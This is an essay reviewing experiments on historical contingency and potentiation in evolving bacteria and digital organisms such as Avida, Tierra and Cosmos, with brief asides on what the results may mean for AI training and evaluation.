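In Avida, the founders with the deepest history were also the best adapted. Depth of history and adaptation were less closely linked in an experiment with bacteria. For *Fitness of evolving bacterial populations is contingent on deep and shallow history* (2022), Smith, Smith and colleagues took four wild strains of *E. coli*. Two of them shared only 57% of their genes, so they were far more distantly related than the clones in the maltose experiment. The researchers then made three modified versions of each strain, each with a different mutation that had been beneficial early in Lenski's long-term experiment. With the unmodified strains, this gave 16 founders. The strain was a founder's deep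 history, and the added mutation was its shallow history.

Each founder started three populations in each of four media, making 192 populations. The media contained glucose, acetate, a mixture of amino acids, or trypsin, a protein that cells must break down before using. After 2,000 generations, the strain a population came from still had a large effect on its fitness. In the amino acids and in trypsin, this effect was larger than the effect of adaptation. The added mutation had little effect on final fitness by itself, and the effect of chance was usually too small to detect.

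Much of the strains' effect came from large initial differences in fitness that 2,000 generations had not removed. The size of those differences is somewhat uncertain, because Smith and colleagues had to estimate them from growth curves. They could not compare the strains by direct competition, since some may carry toxins or viruses that harm others. When they analysed only the gain in fitness, adaptation was the largest contribution, but the strain still had a significant effect in every medium except the amino acids. In glucose and in the amino acids, the added mutation now mattered about as much as the strain, even though it was a single change in a genome of thousands of genes.

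The experiment also shows that room for improvement predicts fitness gains well among founders made from the same strain, but not across strains. Within strains, founders that began fitter gained less in 15 of 16 comparisons. Across all 16 founders, those that began fitter gained less in the amino acids but, if anything, slightly more in the other three media. Smith and colleagues considered whether the least fit strains were simply further from a fitness peak, but then those strains should have gained the most. Relatedness or similarity in what the strains could feed on predicted fitness gains in only 3 of 48 tests, about as many as expected by chance, though tests on four strains can easily miss a real effect.

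Among close relatives, a population's current fitness predicts fairly well how much more it will gain, but among distant relatives the gain depends on something more specific about the genome. It is hard to say which case the Avida founders resemble. They all descended from one ancestor, but those with the longest separate histories had been evolving apart for 66,000 generations at a high mutation rate.

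### Strength of selection, overlap and depth

These experiments suggest that history affects a trait more when selection on that trait is weak, when the old and new environments reward the same things, and when lineages have evolved apart for longer. A longer history reduced adaptation only where the rewards overlapped. Where they didn't overlap, strong selection outweighed even a history five times as long as the period that followed.

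The evidence is strongest for the effect of selection strength. Bundy and colleagues list experiments of similar design on yeast, single-celled algae, a parasite and several kinds of bacteria. In these experiments, adaptation typically had the largest effect on fitness and closely related traits, while chance and history mattered more for traits under little or no selection. The evidence on overlap is much narrower, because both direct tests used Avida and similar sets of logic functions.

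However, even when selection on a trait is weak or absent, the trait keeps the mark of its origin only if random change does not steadily wear it away. Wagenaar and Adami found that populations soon lost functions the new environment did not reward. A logic function needs several instructions to work together, and most changes to them break it, so it decays once selection stops removing the broken versions. Genome length has no working state to lose and can drift either way. In a 2007 Avida experiment that Bundy and colleagues describe, Ostrowski, Ofria and Lenski moved organisms that performed many functions into an environment that rewarded only one. Most of the mutations that destroyed an old function were neutral or harmful in the new environment, so they had spread by luck or alongside a useful mutation. Others spread because they were beneficial there.

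Overlap between the old and new environments is also hard to judge outside a computer, as the switch from glucose to maltose showed. It depends on whether selection still favours the same traits, which an experimenter may not know in advance. Bundy and colleagues tested only the two extremes, in which the new environment rewarded either all of the old functions or none of them. Neither environment penalised an old function, whereas later training of an AI model may penalise an earlier habit.

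Finally, a population's history can largely stop affecting its fitness but still affect other traits, as it did with cell size in the maltose populations. Bundy found something similar in the Orthogonal environment, where adaptation had affected fitness more than history had. He measured how each lineage's fitness in the old environment changed relative to its gain in the new one. After a deep history, this relative change depended as much on the lineage's founder as on chance.

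## Rerunning artificial worlds with the same and with different founders

Bundy's founders had evolved different abilities, but they all descended from one hand-written program and used the same programming language. Some experimenters change much less between runs, varying only the random seed. Others change much more, starting from unrelated programs or using a different language.

### Nineteen runs of one world

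In the 1990s, researchers working with self-copying programs often reported that their results were typical of many runs but rarely gave details. Taylor and Hallam knew of no systematic study of how much such runs differ, so for *Replaying the Tape* (1998) they did 19 runs of a system called Cosmos with the same ancestor and settings, changing only the seed of the random number generator.

Cosmos resembles Thomas Ray's Tierra. Programs in Cosmos live on a 40-by-40 grid and have to collect energy as well as copy themselves. Each run began with 64 ancestors and lasted 300,000 time steps. Whenever the population reached 800, the system killed a tenth of it, and programs with little energy were the most likely to die.

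Taylor and Hallam tracked 12 measures. Five showed no lasting trend and were very similar across runs, except for the flaw rate, which is inherited and is how often a program skips an instruction or executes it twice by mistake. In 16 runs this rate stayed close to the ancestor's, but in three the whole population moved to a higher rate. The number of faulty copies didn't change with it, so Taylor and Hallam attribute the shift to drift.

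The other seven measures, including program length, replication time and the number of different programs, did change over time, and not in the same way in every run. To compare two runs on one of these measures, Taylor and Hallam took ten equally spaced values from each, subtracted one set from the other and averaged the differences. If the two runs were equivalent, each difference could just as easily have had the opposite sign, so they calculated the average for all 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of signs and counted how many were at least as extreme as the real one. They did this for all 19 × 18 / 2 = 171 pairs of runs.

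By this test, each run differed significantly from 4 to 13 of the 18 others on average, depending on the measure. Many of these differences disappeared at a stricter threshold, so Taylor and Hallam estimated that a run really differed from about a third to a half of the others. They then repeated the test on the changes between consecutive sample points instead of the values themselves. This time almost no run differed from any other, and five of the seven measures showed no significant differences.

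An invented example shows how both results can be true. Suppose that a genome loses either 2 or 6 instructions in each of ten intervals, with equal probability. Every run follows this rule, so the average loss per interval is 4 instructions, with a standard deviation of 2. The variances of independent losses add up, so the standard deviation of the total after ten intervals is 2 × √10, or about 6.3. Two runs will typically end about seven instructions apart even though they follow the same rule throughout, because nothing in the rule reduces the differences that build up between them.

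In this example, an early difference has no effect on what happens later. If an early mutation changed which later mutations were useful, runs might start to change at different rates, and the second test should detect this. Taylor and Hallam found no sign of it, but their test was probably too insensitive to rule it out. The test has a 5% chance of a false alarm in each direction, so chance alone should have produced about 18 × 0.1 = 1.8 significant differences per run, but they found between 0 and 0.4.

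Taylor and Hallam also wanted to know how many runs an experimenter needs. If a run differs from at least a third of the others, the chance that one rerun looks the same as the original is at most about 2/3. The chance that n reruns all look the same is then at most (2/3)ⁿ. To be 95% confident of seeing at least one different outcome, an experimenter needs

(2/3)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(2/3) ≈ 7.39.

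That means eight reruns, or nine runs including the original.

The rule depends on the figure of 2/3, which comes from one system with one group of settings. Taylor and Hallam expect it to apply broadly to similar platforms, but they doubt that it has much bearing on biology. Nine runs are also far too few to find rare outcomes reliably. If a trait evolves in one run out of 20, an experimenter needs 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

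### A different first program

Avida's usual ancestor is also the work of a human programmer, who designed it to evolve well. In *Evolvability Tradeoffs in Emergent Digital Replicators*, LaBar, Hintze and Adami (2016) looked for ancestors that nobody had designed. They tested a billion random genomes of 15 instructions and found 75 that could reproduce.

Of these replicators, 62 belong to a class that LaBar and colleagues named "hc", 12 belong to a class they named "fg", and one is a hybrid. The names come from the letters that stand for typical pairs of instructions. The classes differ in how they prepare to copy. An Avida organism copies instructions from a "read" position to a "write" position, which must be one genome length apart. An hc-replicator takes the number 15 from the step that sets aside memory and moves the write position ahead by that amount. An fg-replicator runs through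 its copying loop about 15 times just to move both positions forward, then sends the read position back to the start.

The fg method is slower. If the loop has L instructions, of which V do the copying, LaBar and colleagues calculate that the fittest hc-replicators need 15 − L + 15L/V steps to reproduce, while fg-replicators need 15L more. With a loop of five instructions, one of which copies, hc-replicators need 85 steps and fg-replicators need 160.

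LaBar and colleagues founded ten populations from each replicator and let them evolve for 1,000 generations in an environment where only copying speed mattered. The founders whose descendants became fittest were all hc-replicators. They then restarted from the original 75 replicators, rewarded the nine logic functions and ran the populations for 10,000 generations. This time the fg-replicators did better. Seven of the 12 evolved at least one function in all ten populations, and only two never evolved any. Only one of the 62 hc-replicators evolved a function in every population, and 36 never evolved any.

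The proposed explanation is that hc-replicators readily acquire mutations early on that speed up copying, and in such a short genome these occupy positions that a logic function would need. The fg-replicators acquire fewer such mutations, so more of their instructions remain neutral and free to change. To test this, LaBar and colleagues took the fittest descendants from the first experiment, which had already adapted to copy quickly, and rewarded them for logic functions. After this earlier selection for speed, the number of hc-replicators that evolved a function in at least one population fell from 26 to 7, while the number of fg-replicators that did so stayed at 10.

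This trade-off may depend on how short the genomes were. In *Origin of Life in a Digital Microcosm*, C G, LaBar and colleagues (2017) tested all 26⁸, or about 209 billion, genomes of eight instructions, the shortest length at which an Avida organism can replicate. Of these, 914 could replicate. They belong to the same two classes, and every series of single substitutions from one class to the other passes through a genome that can't replicate.

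C G and colleagues founded ten populations from each of the 914 replicators and let their genomes grow. Almost all the replicators became fitter, but fg-replicators improved more, grew longer genomes and were the only ones to evolve logic functions, so there was no longer a trade-off. C G and colleagues think letting the genomes grow explains the difference from the earlier result. That is plausible, although the experiments also differed in the length of the founders and in how long the populations evolved.

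In another experiment, C G and colleagues put ten copies of each of the 914 replicators into a single population and let them compete for 50,000 updates. They then traced the most common final genome back to its founder. They ran this competition 200 times. Three founders won 131 times, and most of the other winners were close relatives of those three. The three founders contain the same eight instructions and differ only in the position of the one that sets aside memory. They were also the fittest replicators at the start.

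The founder therefore matters a great deal if it is alone and much less if it competes with every alternative. C G and colleagues conclude that historical contingency plays only a minor role in early evolution. That is fair for the mixed populations, but no logic functions evolved in the populations founded by a single hc-replicator. The competition also favoured founders that were fit at the start, which need not be the ones with the most potential. In this case they were the same, but C G and colleagues point out that a founder with less potential could win, and it would then limit everything that evolved afterwards.

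### Copying methods that can be replaced

Avida's language includes special instructions for reproducing, so a replicator only has to combine them. The programs in *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues, 2026) have no such instructions. The experiment starts with 524,288 random programs of 32 bytes each, written in the machine code of the Z80, a 1970s microprocessor. When two programs meet, the system joins them into one 64-byte program, runs it and splits the result in half. A program is copied only if the code happens to write one half over the other.

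The population is divided among 32 grids, or niches, each with its own polynomial for the programs to calculate. A program that calculates its niche's polynomial correctly is about two to three times as likely to be chosen for a meeting as one that fails. Being chosen more often helps a program spread only if it can also copy itself.

Cicala and colleagues ran the system with 100 different seeds, and self-copying programs consistently took over. The first to spread used a long chain of paired instructions to copy themselves. Each pair copied two bytes, and the chain filled the program. As these programs spread, the number of solved tasks fell because the programs had no room for anything else. Later, programs built around LDIR, an instruction that copies a whole block of memory, replaced them. These needed only a few bytes for copying, and the number of solved tasks rose again.

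The early replicators therefore did not determine how later programs copied themselves, whereas the hc- and fg-replicators in Avida could not easily switch methods. One reason is that the LDIR programs had an advantage even without any tasks, because they were more likely to keep working after a mutation. Another may be that programs in this system constantly overwrite one another. A better method can arise anywhere in the population and spread, and it does not have to descend from the method it replaces.

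Cicala and colleagues then removed LDIR and two related instructions from the language. A different compact method evolved, a loop that copies one byte at a time. It took over much more slowly, and consistently only when there were tasks to solve. Without tasks, the change was still incomplete after ten million rounds. Compact copying therefore evolved repeatably, but its form and how long it took depended on the instructions available.

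### A different language

Experimenters can also change the language programs are written in, which determines what every mutation does. In ordinary machine code almost any random change breaks a program, so Ray (1991), in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, restricted Tierra's language to 32 instructions. That is the same order of magnitude as the genetic code, which translates 64 three-letter "codons" into 20 amino acids. He also borrowed a way of locating code from molecular biology. A Tierra program jumps to the nearest pattern that complements its own, rather than to a numbered location in memory, so the pattern 0001 leads to 1110, much as one molecule binds to another with a matching surface.

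Ray wrote an ancestor of 80 instructions that could only copy itself, and placed it in a shared memory with room for 60,000 instructions. A program can write only in its own block of memory, but it can execute its neighbours' code. This allows a program without a working copying routine to live as a parasite, by jumping to a matching pattern inside a neighbour and using the neighbour's routine. Parasites evolved, followed by immune hosts and by hyper-parasites that exploited the parasites, though Ray had not programmed any of these interactions.

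To find out how much depended on the language, Ray adapted the ancestor to four different instruction sets and ran evolution in each. He reports the work in *Evolution, complexity, entropy, and artificial reality* (1994). In Tierra, shorter programs copy themselves faster, so the length of the shortest program to evolve is a simple measure of success. Ray's *Evolutionary Patterns in Four Different Worlds* gives these lengths for all 28 runs, sorted here from shortest to longest:

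| Instruction set | Length of ancestor | Shortest program in each run | Average relative to ancestor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73 | 22, 26, 27, 27 | 35% |
| 2 | 94 | 54, 54, 55, 55, 56, 57, 57, 60 | 60% |
| 3 | 93 | 34, 36, 37, 40, 49, 53, 54, 54 | 48% |
| 4 | 82 | 23, 23, 23, 24, 26, 26, 35, 43 | 34% |

Programs became much shorter in every run, but how much shorter depended strongly on the language. Even the worst run with set 4 produced a shorter program than the best run with set 2. Part of this gap may reflect how many instructions each language needs for a copying routine.

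The seed also mattered more in some languages than in others. With set 2, all eight runs ended within six instructions of each other. With set 3, four runs reached 40 instructions or fewer and the other four stopped at about 50. That would be consistent with a fitness landscape with two main peaks, although eight runs are too few to be sure. With set 4, six runs ended at almost the same length and two stopped shrinking well before that. The longer programs took more processor time to replicate. Ray reports that a program of 24 instructions needed 95 cycles and one of 43 needed 143, compared with 688 for the set 4 ancestor.

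The pace of evolution also varied. With sets 2 and 3, programs shrank gradually. With set 4, long periods without change alternated with sudden jumps, and runs took from 350 to 2,000 generations to level off. But at least one trick, which programmers call loop unrolling, evolved in more than one language. The program copies two or three instructions on each pass through its loop instead of one, so it spends less time on the steps that keep the loop going.

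Bryson (2012), in *The Evolutionary Potential of Populations on Complex Fitness Landscapes*, ran a much larger experiment in Avida and reached a different conclusion. He tested 25 modified versions of Avida's language in seven environments, with 200 populations for each combination, and found final fitness "remarkably stable". Giving processors up to 16 slots for holding numbers, instead of 3, made little difference. Even deliberately bad changes did little harm. Adding an instruction that kills any organism that executes it had no significant effect in any environment. Adding 30 copies of a useless instruction meant that more than half of randomly chosen instructions did nothing, but populations in the standard environment evolved only about one fewer of the nine logic functions.

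Bryson found larger effects in some environments than in others. The table compares Avida's default language with a version that combines features from all six groups of changes he tried. Each figure is the median share of available tasks that populations mastered.

| Environment | Default language | Combined changes |
|---|---|---|
| 9 logic functions | 83.4% | 94.5% |
| 9 logic functions, limited resources | 90.8% | 94.1% |
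| 77 logic functions | 18.5% | 54.9% |
| Fibonacci numbers | 20.2% | 45.9% |
| Producing 12 specific numbers | 14.6% | 15.0% |
| Following a marked path | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Sorting ten numbers | 0.01% | 0% |

In the first two environments, populations with the default language were already close to the maximum, so a better language could not help much. In the last two, populations achieved almost nothing with either language. In the other three, populations had made some progress and had plenty of room for more. Changing the language more than doubled success with the 77 logic functions and with the Fibonacci numbers, but it made little difference on the task of producing 12 specific numbers. Some of the stability therefore comes from tasks that were too easy or too hard to show a difference.

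The effect also persisted when populations had more time. Bryson ran 50 populations for five times as long in the environment with 77 functions. Under the default language, 16 of them mastered at least half the functions, compared with 40 under the combined changes.

Bryson and Ray also asked somewhat different questions. Bryson and Ofria (2013) explain in *Understanding Evolutionary Potential in Virtual CPU Instruction Set Architectures* that the Avida work was meant to engineer a good general-purpose language, so most of the versions were attempts to improve one design. Ray compared four designs that differed in how programs move numbers around. Bryson mainly measured what organisms could do, and many different programs can perform the same logic function. Ray measured how short a program could become, which depends directly on what each instruction does. Changing the language may therefore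 have little effect on what organisms can do but a large effect on the code they use to do it.

### The influence of other organisms

Programs in Cosmos could send messages to one another, but they did not evolve communication and affected one another mainly by taking up space and energy. Taylor and Hallam warned that contingency might play a different role where organisms interact more, and suggested repeating their experiment in Tierra. According to the University of Delaware's Messenger, Ray saw Tierra as an illustration of the theory that organisms diversify primarily by adapting to one another.

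Interaction can make an outcome more repeatable by providing intermediate steps. In the experiment by Cicala and colleagues, 5% of meetings were with a program drawn at random from all the niches, so solutions could move from one niche to another. Without these meetings, populations solved nothing harder than linear polynomials. A population 32 times larger than a niche, working on a single task, also made little progress, even with partial credit for nearly correct answers. Solutions to harder tasks typically came from lineages that had passed through a niche with an easier task.

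The routes were less repeatable than the solutions. Cicala and colleagues recorded which solved niche each successful lineage had last received material from. Programs that had to evolve their own way of copying reached the same task from several different niches in different runs, while most runs with built-in copying reached it from the same niche. A higher mutation rate did not explain the difference. Varied routes were not an advantage in themselves, since the populations with built-in copying solved more of the harder tasks.

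Some kinds of organisation may recur even without organisms that copy themselves. Taylor and Hallam describe a 1994 paper in which Walter Fontana and Leo Buss asked what would be conserved if "the tape were played twice". Fontana and Buss used an artificial chemistry, a system of abstract objects that react with one another, and studied the groups that maintained themselves. According to Taylor and Hallam, the results suggest that several general features of organisation would emerge in any comparable system.

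Olson, Mirmomeni and colleagues (2013), in *Evolved digital ecosystems*, examined whole communities in Avida. Each of the nine logic functions gave access to its own resource, which flowed in at a limited rate. Competitors would deplete every resource that a generalist used, so populations split into species that specialised in different resources. The researchers let 100 populations evolve for a million updates. In further sets of 100 populations, they killed organisms at random halfway through until between 1 and 500 remained, then let evolution continue.

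The undisturbed populations ended with 3.55 species on average. None of the other sets differed significantly, including the one in which a single organism had survived. Populations in every set also divided their consumption among the nine resources in almost the same proportions, with a correlation of at least 0.98 between the disturbed and undisturbed sets.

The species themselves were not the same. To compare two communities, Olson and colleagues described each species by how much it used each of the nine resources, then paired the species to make the total difference as small as possible. Identical communities would score zero. Halfway through, the average difference between two separate populations was 2.66. By the end, an undisturbed population differed from its halfway state by 2.07, and one reduced to a single organism differed by 1.93. The catastrophe had not made the community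 change more than it would have anyway.

Olson and colleagues conclude that constant change eventually eliminates the effect of historical disturbances. Their figures support this for the disturbance, but not for history as a whole. After half a million updates, or about 25,000 generations, an undisturbed community still differed clearly less from its own past (2.07) than from an unrelated community (2.66), so some trace of each population's history had survived.

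The number of species and the overall use of resources were therefore much more repeatable than how the species divided the resources. The design of the environment probably contributed to this. All nine resources had the same value, so a species could switch between two equally plentiful ones without a disadvantage. Olson and colleagues suggest that this made many changes neutral and that resources of unequal value might give a different result.

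## Early changes that make later outcomes likely

Comparing communities at the end of a run can show that some effect of their history has survived, but not which past event caused it. Researchers can find that event with analytic replays, in which they restart one population from successive points in its past and see when the odds of a later outcome changed.

Biologists call those odds potentiation, meaning the probability that a given trait will evolve from a given state. *Identifying potentiating events in evolutionary search using replay experiments* (Ferguson and Lalejini, 2026) distinguishes actualizing events, which confer a trait, from potentiating events, which happen earlier and make the trait more likely. The three invented mutations from the first section illustrate the difference. With random uphill moves, a population that starts with none of them has a two-thirds chance of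 reaching the highest peak, ABC. If it gains A first, it always reaches ABC, so A is potentiating even though it adds only 0.10 to fitness. C adds twice as much, but a population that gains it first never reaches ABC. If C comes after A and B, it is the actualizing mutation, because it completes ABC.

### How replays find the moment

Ferguson and Lalejini divide a replay experiment into five steps:

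1. Choose a well-defined outcome and a population in which it occurred.
2. Record the state of that population at several points in its past.
3. Restart evolution many times from each recorded state, with the same settings but different random events.
4. Check which of these replays produce the outcome.
5. Compare the success rates and look for a jump between neighbouring starting points.

Replay experiments are most useful for rare outcomes. If 50 out of 50 populations solve a problem from the same start, that start was already fully potentiated, and replays from later points can't show any increase. Replaying every generation takes a lot of computing time, so experimenters often begin with widely spaced starting points and add more wherever the success rate jumps. If two mutations occurred together at the jump, they can build genomes that contain only one of them and replay from those.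 Ferguson and Lalejini call this an engineered replay, because it starts from a state that never existed in the population's history.

### A food that *E. coli* could not use

The best-known replay experiment concerns the flask of *E. coli* that evolved to feed on citrate, one of the 12 in Lenski's long-term experiment. *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population* (Blount, 2011) describes it in detail and includes the 2008 study by Blount, Borland and Lenski. The medium contains about 12 times as many molecules of citrate as of glucose. The citrate is there largely by accident. A microbiologist added it to an early version of the recipe in the 1940s because it helped penicillin kill bacteria, and later users kept it. *E. coli* can process citrate inside the cell, but normally can't bring it in when oxygen is present.

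No population evolved the ability to live on citrate for more than 30,000 generations. In January 2003, one flask turned unusually cloudy. The lab suspected contamination, discarded the population and restarted it from the sample frozen at generation 33,000. Within three weeks it was cloudy again, and tests showed that the cells were descendants of the original strain and were living on citrate. Blount later found weak citrate users in the sample from generation 31,500. They had grown to 19% of the population by generation 32,500 and then fallen to about 1%, probably because a competitor had acquired a useful mutation. They later improved and took over.

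Blount considered two explanations for the long delay. The final mutation might be extremely rare, in which case replays from any point in the population's past should be equally unlikely to succeed. Or an earlier mutation might have made citrate use more likely to evolve, in which case replays from later samples should succeed more often. He ran three experiments. In the first, populations evolved in flasks for about 3,700 generations under the original conditions. In the other two, he spread large numbers of cells on plates where citrate was the only food and waited 59 days in one experiment and 45 in the other. The table shows how many replays produced citrate users, grouped by the generation they started from.

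| Experiment | Ancestor to 15,000 | 20,000 to 30,000 | 30,500 to 32,500 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (flasks) | 0 of 12 | 0 of 30 | 4 of 30 | 4 of 72 |
| Second (plates) | 0 of 40 | 0 of 150 | 5 of 150 | 5 of 340 |
| Third (plates) | 0 of 800 | 4 of 1,200 | 4 of 800 | 8 of 2,800 |

Blount tested the pattern by comparing the average starting generation of the successful replays with the average expected if every starting point were equally likely to succeed. In all three experiments, the successful replays started from later generations on average than expected, with p-values of 0.0085, 0.0007 and 0.08, and a combined p-value below 0.0001. The largest experiment gave the weakest result, mainly because a single clone from generation 20,000 produced two of the experiment's eight citrate users.

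Even the potentiated clones rarely evolved citrate use. Blount estimated their rate of mutation to citrate use at about 6.6 × 10⁻¹³ per cell per generation, hundreds of times lower than the usual rate for a change to one particular letter of the genome. He found no citrate users among 8.4 × 10¹² ancestral cells. If the expected number of mutants were 3, there would be a 5% chance of seeing none, so the ancestral rate is probably no higher than 3 / (8.4 × 10¹²), or 3.6 × 10⁻¹³. The estimate for the potentiated clones rests on just two mutants, and its margin of error extends well below that ceiling. The mutation rates alone would therefore be weak evidence for potentiation, and the case rests mostly on the replays. The potentiated clones and the ancestor regained the ability to use arabinose equally often, so Blount ruled out a general rise in the mutation rate as the explanation.

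The actualizing mutation was a duplication that put a copy of a silent gene for a citrate transporter next to a genetic switch that is active when oxygen is present. The potentiating mutations were harder to identify. At least three lineages had coexisted in the flask for over 10,000 generations before citrate use evolved. Blount found genotypes capable of evolving it in all three, though not equally often, and concluded that several mutations were involved. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, still described the full set of events as unknown. They argue that the population also had to keep its potential to evolve citrate use until competition subsided, which would fit the fact that the early citrate users nearly disappeared.

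Not everyone accepts this as a case of contingency. In *Similar Data, Different Conclusions*, Taylor reports that other scientists got *E. coli* to use citrate sooner by changing the experimental conditions, and considers the resulting dispute mostly semantic. Minnich and Hovde, who worked on those faster experiments, still dispute the usual interpretation in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype* (2025). Their results do show that potentiation depends on the environment as well as the genome, so a trait is hard to evolve only under particular conditions. But Blount compared early and late clones under the same conditions, so faster evolution under different conditions doesn't explain why the late clones did better. Blount and colleagues also point out that after 65,000 generations of the long-term experiment, citrate use had evolved in only one of the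 12 populations.

### Simpler functions as a foundation

In Avida, experimenters can also change what selection rewards during an experiment. Lenski and colleagues evolved 50 populations under identical conditions and, in one of them, traced a lineage to EQU, the hardest of the nine logic functions. EQU evolved in 23 of the 50 populations, so the ancestor's potentiation for EQU was about 46% in that environment.

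Lenski and colleagues then removed the rewards for one or two of the eight simpler functions at a time. They ran ten populations in each of the 36 possible environments. EQU evolved at least once in every environment and in 124 of the 360 populations, or 34%. The drop from 46% could be due to chance. But when they rewarded only EQU, it evolved in none of 50 populations, even though these populations produced about 75% more genotypes on average.

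The genome of the first organism in the traced lineage to perform EQU helps explain this. It had 60 instructions, and EQU needed 35 of them. Of those 35, 22 were also necessary for simpler functions. Eight of the 35 came from the ancestor, and all but one of the other 27 had appeared in the lineage before any organism could perform EQU. Selection preserved code that EQU would later need only because simpler functions were rewarded.

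EQU therefore depended on having some simpler functions to build on, but not on any particular one. Each of the eight simpler functions was missing from at least one of the 23 organisms whose offspring first performed EQU. The lineages took between 51 and 721 mutational steps to evolve it. EQU depended on history much less than citrate use did, because many different histories could lead to it.

A harmful step came just before EQU in five of the 23 populations, including the one with the traced lineage. Undoing that step eliminated the function in three of the five. In those three, the organism's code relied on the harmful mutation, but the population might still have evolved EQU by another route without it. Finding out would require rerunning evolution.

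### Evolution without harmful mutations

Covert (2010), in *On the Beneficial Effects of Deleterious Mutations*, prevented harmful mutations from entering Avida populations. In one treatment, the system reversed each harmful mutation as soon as it arose. Reversing mutations also lowers their total number, which could by itself slow evolution, so in another treatment the system replaced each harmful mutation with a random one that was beneficial, neutral or lethal. He ran 50 populations under each treatment, and both groups ended up less fit than 50 ordinary populations.

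That result is surprising because harmful mutations are by definition bad for the organisms that first carry them. A later experiment, which Covert describes in an account of work he published with Lenski, Wilke and Ofria in 2013, indicated that few of them produce the benefit. The researchers followed the winning lineages of 50 ordinary populations over 45,000 generations and undid each harmful mutation in turn to see what would have happened without it. Only 36 of the mutations had both become advantageous because of later mutations and brought new beneficial mutations within reach. Eleven of those, or about one for every five populations, were necessary for the population's continued evolution. Covert thinks that evolution would have stalled without these few mutations, possibly for a very long time.

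One lineage in Covert's dissertation also shows how a beneficial mutation can hinder later evolution. An early improvement to the copying loop let organisms reproduce slightly faster and spread to more than 10,000 genomes, but it made EQU very difficult, perhaps impossible, to evolve. The later "harmful" mutation replaced this improvement, which slowed reproduction again but restored the lineage's chance of evolving EQU. This resembles the trade-off between copying speed and logic functions that LaBar and colleagues found in their hc-replicators.

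### A harmful mutation that led to learning

The Avida experiments above began with organisms that had never performed EQU, but replays can also start after a population has lost a trait. Yedid, Ofria and Lenski ran a study of this kind in 2008 and concluded that historical and contingent factors affect whether a complex feature evolves again after a mass extinction, according to Ferguson and Ofria's *Potentiating Mutations Facilitate the Evolution of Associative Learning in Digital Organisms*. So even when a community recovers its number of species, as in the experiment by Olson and colleagues, a particular ability may not return.

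Ferguson and Ofria's own study, from 2023, tracked potentiation one mutation at a time. Their organisms followed a path with left and right turns, and at each turn an organism could read a number that stood for the direction. Avida chose the two numbers at random for each newborn, so organisms could not inherit them and had to learn them during their lives. The first turn on every path was a left, so an organism could follow the path perfectly by remembering the first turn's number as "left" and treating the other as "right". Each additional correct move raised fitness by 25%.

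Only 16 of the 200 populations evolved this kind of learning and kept it. In most of the others, organisms turned the same way every time and backed up when that was wrong. Ferguson and Ofria chose four of the successful lineages and restarted evolution from every 50th mutational step, up to step 1,000. They then restarted it from every step in the stretch where potentiation had risen most, with about 50 replays per step. The table shows the step that raised potentiation most in each lineage.

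| Lineage | Immediate effect on fitness | Change in potentiation | Steps until learning appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | Rose to 92% | 53 |
| B | Beneficial | Rose from 44% to 80% | 91 |
| C | Harmful | Rose by 64 percentage points | 26 |
| D | None | Rose by 50 percentage points | 8 |

In lineage C, organisms had been telling left from right by checking which of two numbers was smaller. This worked only when the number for left was smaller, which was half the time. The harmful mutation, at step 279, changed the check to whether the two numbers were equal, which works for any pair of numbers. At first the rest of the program couldn't use the new check, so the organisms lost even the unreliable learning they had. A mutation at step 285 then combined with the new check to raise fitness far above its earlier level, and full learning appeared at step 305.

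Lineage A shows that potentiation can also be lost. A mutation at step 432 raised it above 50% by adding a comparison that would be required for learning later, but by step 480 it had fallen back to about 20%. The program also contained code that sometimes stored the number for left. Nothing used that information yet, so the code was neutral. Selection did not preserve it, and other mutations broke it before later ones could make it useful.

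With 50 replays and a true success rate near 50%, each estimate has a standard error of about 7 percentage points (√(0.5 × 0.5 / 50)). The difference between two estimates has a standard error of about 10 points, so a jump of 64 points is much too large to be due to chance. Ferguson and Ofria counted any rise of 25 points or more as potentiating. That threshold is less reliable when a stretch contains up to 100 steps, because more comparisons make it more likely that at least one rise will pass it by chance.

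They also looked for a sign that could identify potentiating mutations as they happen, but found none. The number of learning genomes within two mutations rose from under 800 to over 100,000 at the crucial step in lineage D, but it fell at that step in lineage C and was zero both before and after it in lineage B. In lineages B and C, the mutation opened a longer route, which counting nearby solutions can't detect.

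### The same score with different prospects

Ferguson and Lalejini followed whole populations instead of single lineages. They used genetic programming, a form of genetic algorithm that evolves programs. Each program had to label a whole number as small if below 1,000, large if above 2,000, and neither otherwise. Each population had 500 programs and evolved for 200 generations. A program's fitness was the percentage of 100 test cases it got right.

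Of 1,000 populations, 529 never got beyond 75%, a local optimum where most small changes make a program worse. Only three produced a perfect solution. Ferguson and Lalejini saved the complete population at every generation of those three runs until the solution appeared, then replayed each saved state 100 times, for a total of about 37,000 runs.

In population A, the best program scored 48% until generation 28, when the best score jumped to 75%. That jump hardly changed the population's chance of eventually evolving a perfect solution. The chance rose from 1% to 40% at generation 39, while the best score stayed at 75%. By generation 57, practically every replay succeeded, though the original population didn't produce its perfect solution until generation 75.

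In population B, the chance of success fluctuated between 0% and 13% for a long time, then jumped from 5% to 62% at generation 93. The best score rose in the same generation, but only from 75% to 76%, which few observers would have thought important. In population C, the best score passed 75% without any increase in the chance of success, which even fell substantially at one point. The score then reached 99% and stayed there until around generation 170, when a single event both made the solution likely and produced it.

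The experiment's design may explain part of the fall in population C. Every replay had to finish by generation 200, so replays that started later had less time. A population that does not change will therefore appear to lose potential. The same design makes the jumps in A and B more convincing, because those populations became more likely to succeed despite having less time left.

It is not clear what happened in population A at generation 39. In B and C, the lineage that later dominated had acquired two mutations at the crucial moment, but in A it had acquired none. A promising program may already have existed at generation 38, but in so few copies that most replays lost it by chance. By generation 39, it may have left enough offspring to survive. Ferguson and Lalejini note that potentiating events need not be mutations, since selection or the positions of organisms can also change what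 a population is likely to do next.

These runs show that the likely outcome can change greatly while current performance stays the same. The best programs in population A at generations 38 and 39 had the same score, but one population was very likely to fail and the other had a fair chance of success. The score can also rise without making success much more likely, as with the jump to 75%. If AI training has similar turning points, testing a model's present behaviour would not reveal them.

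### Only the successes

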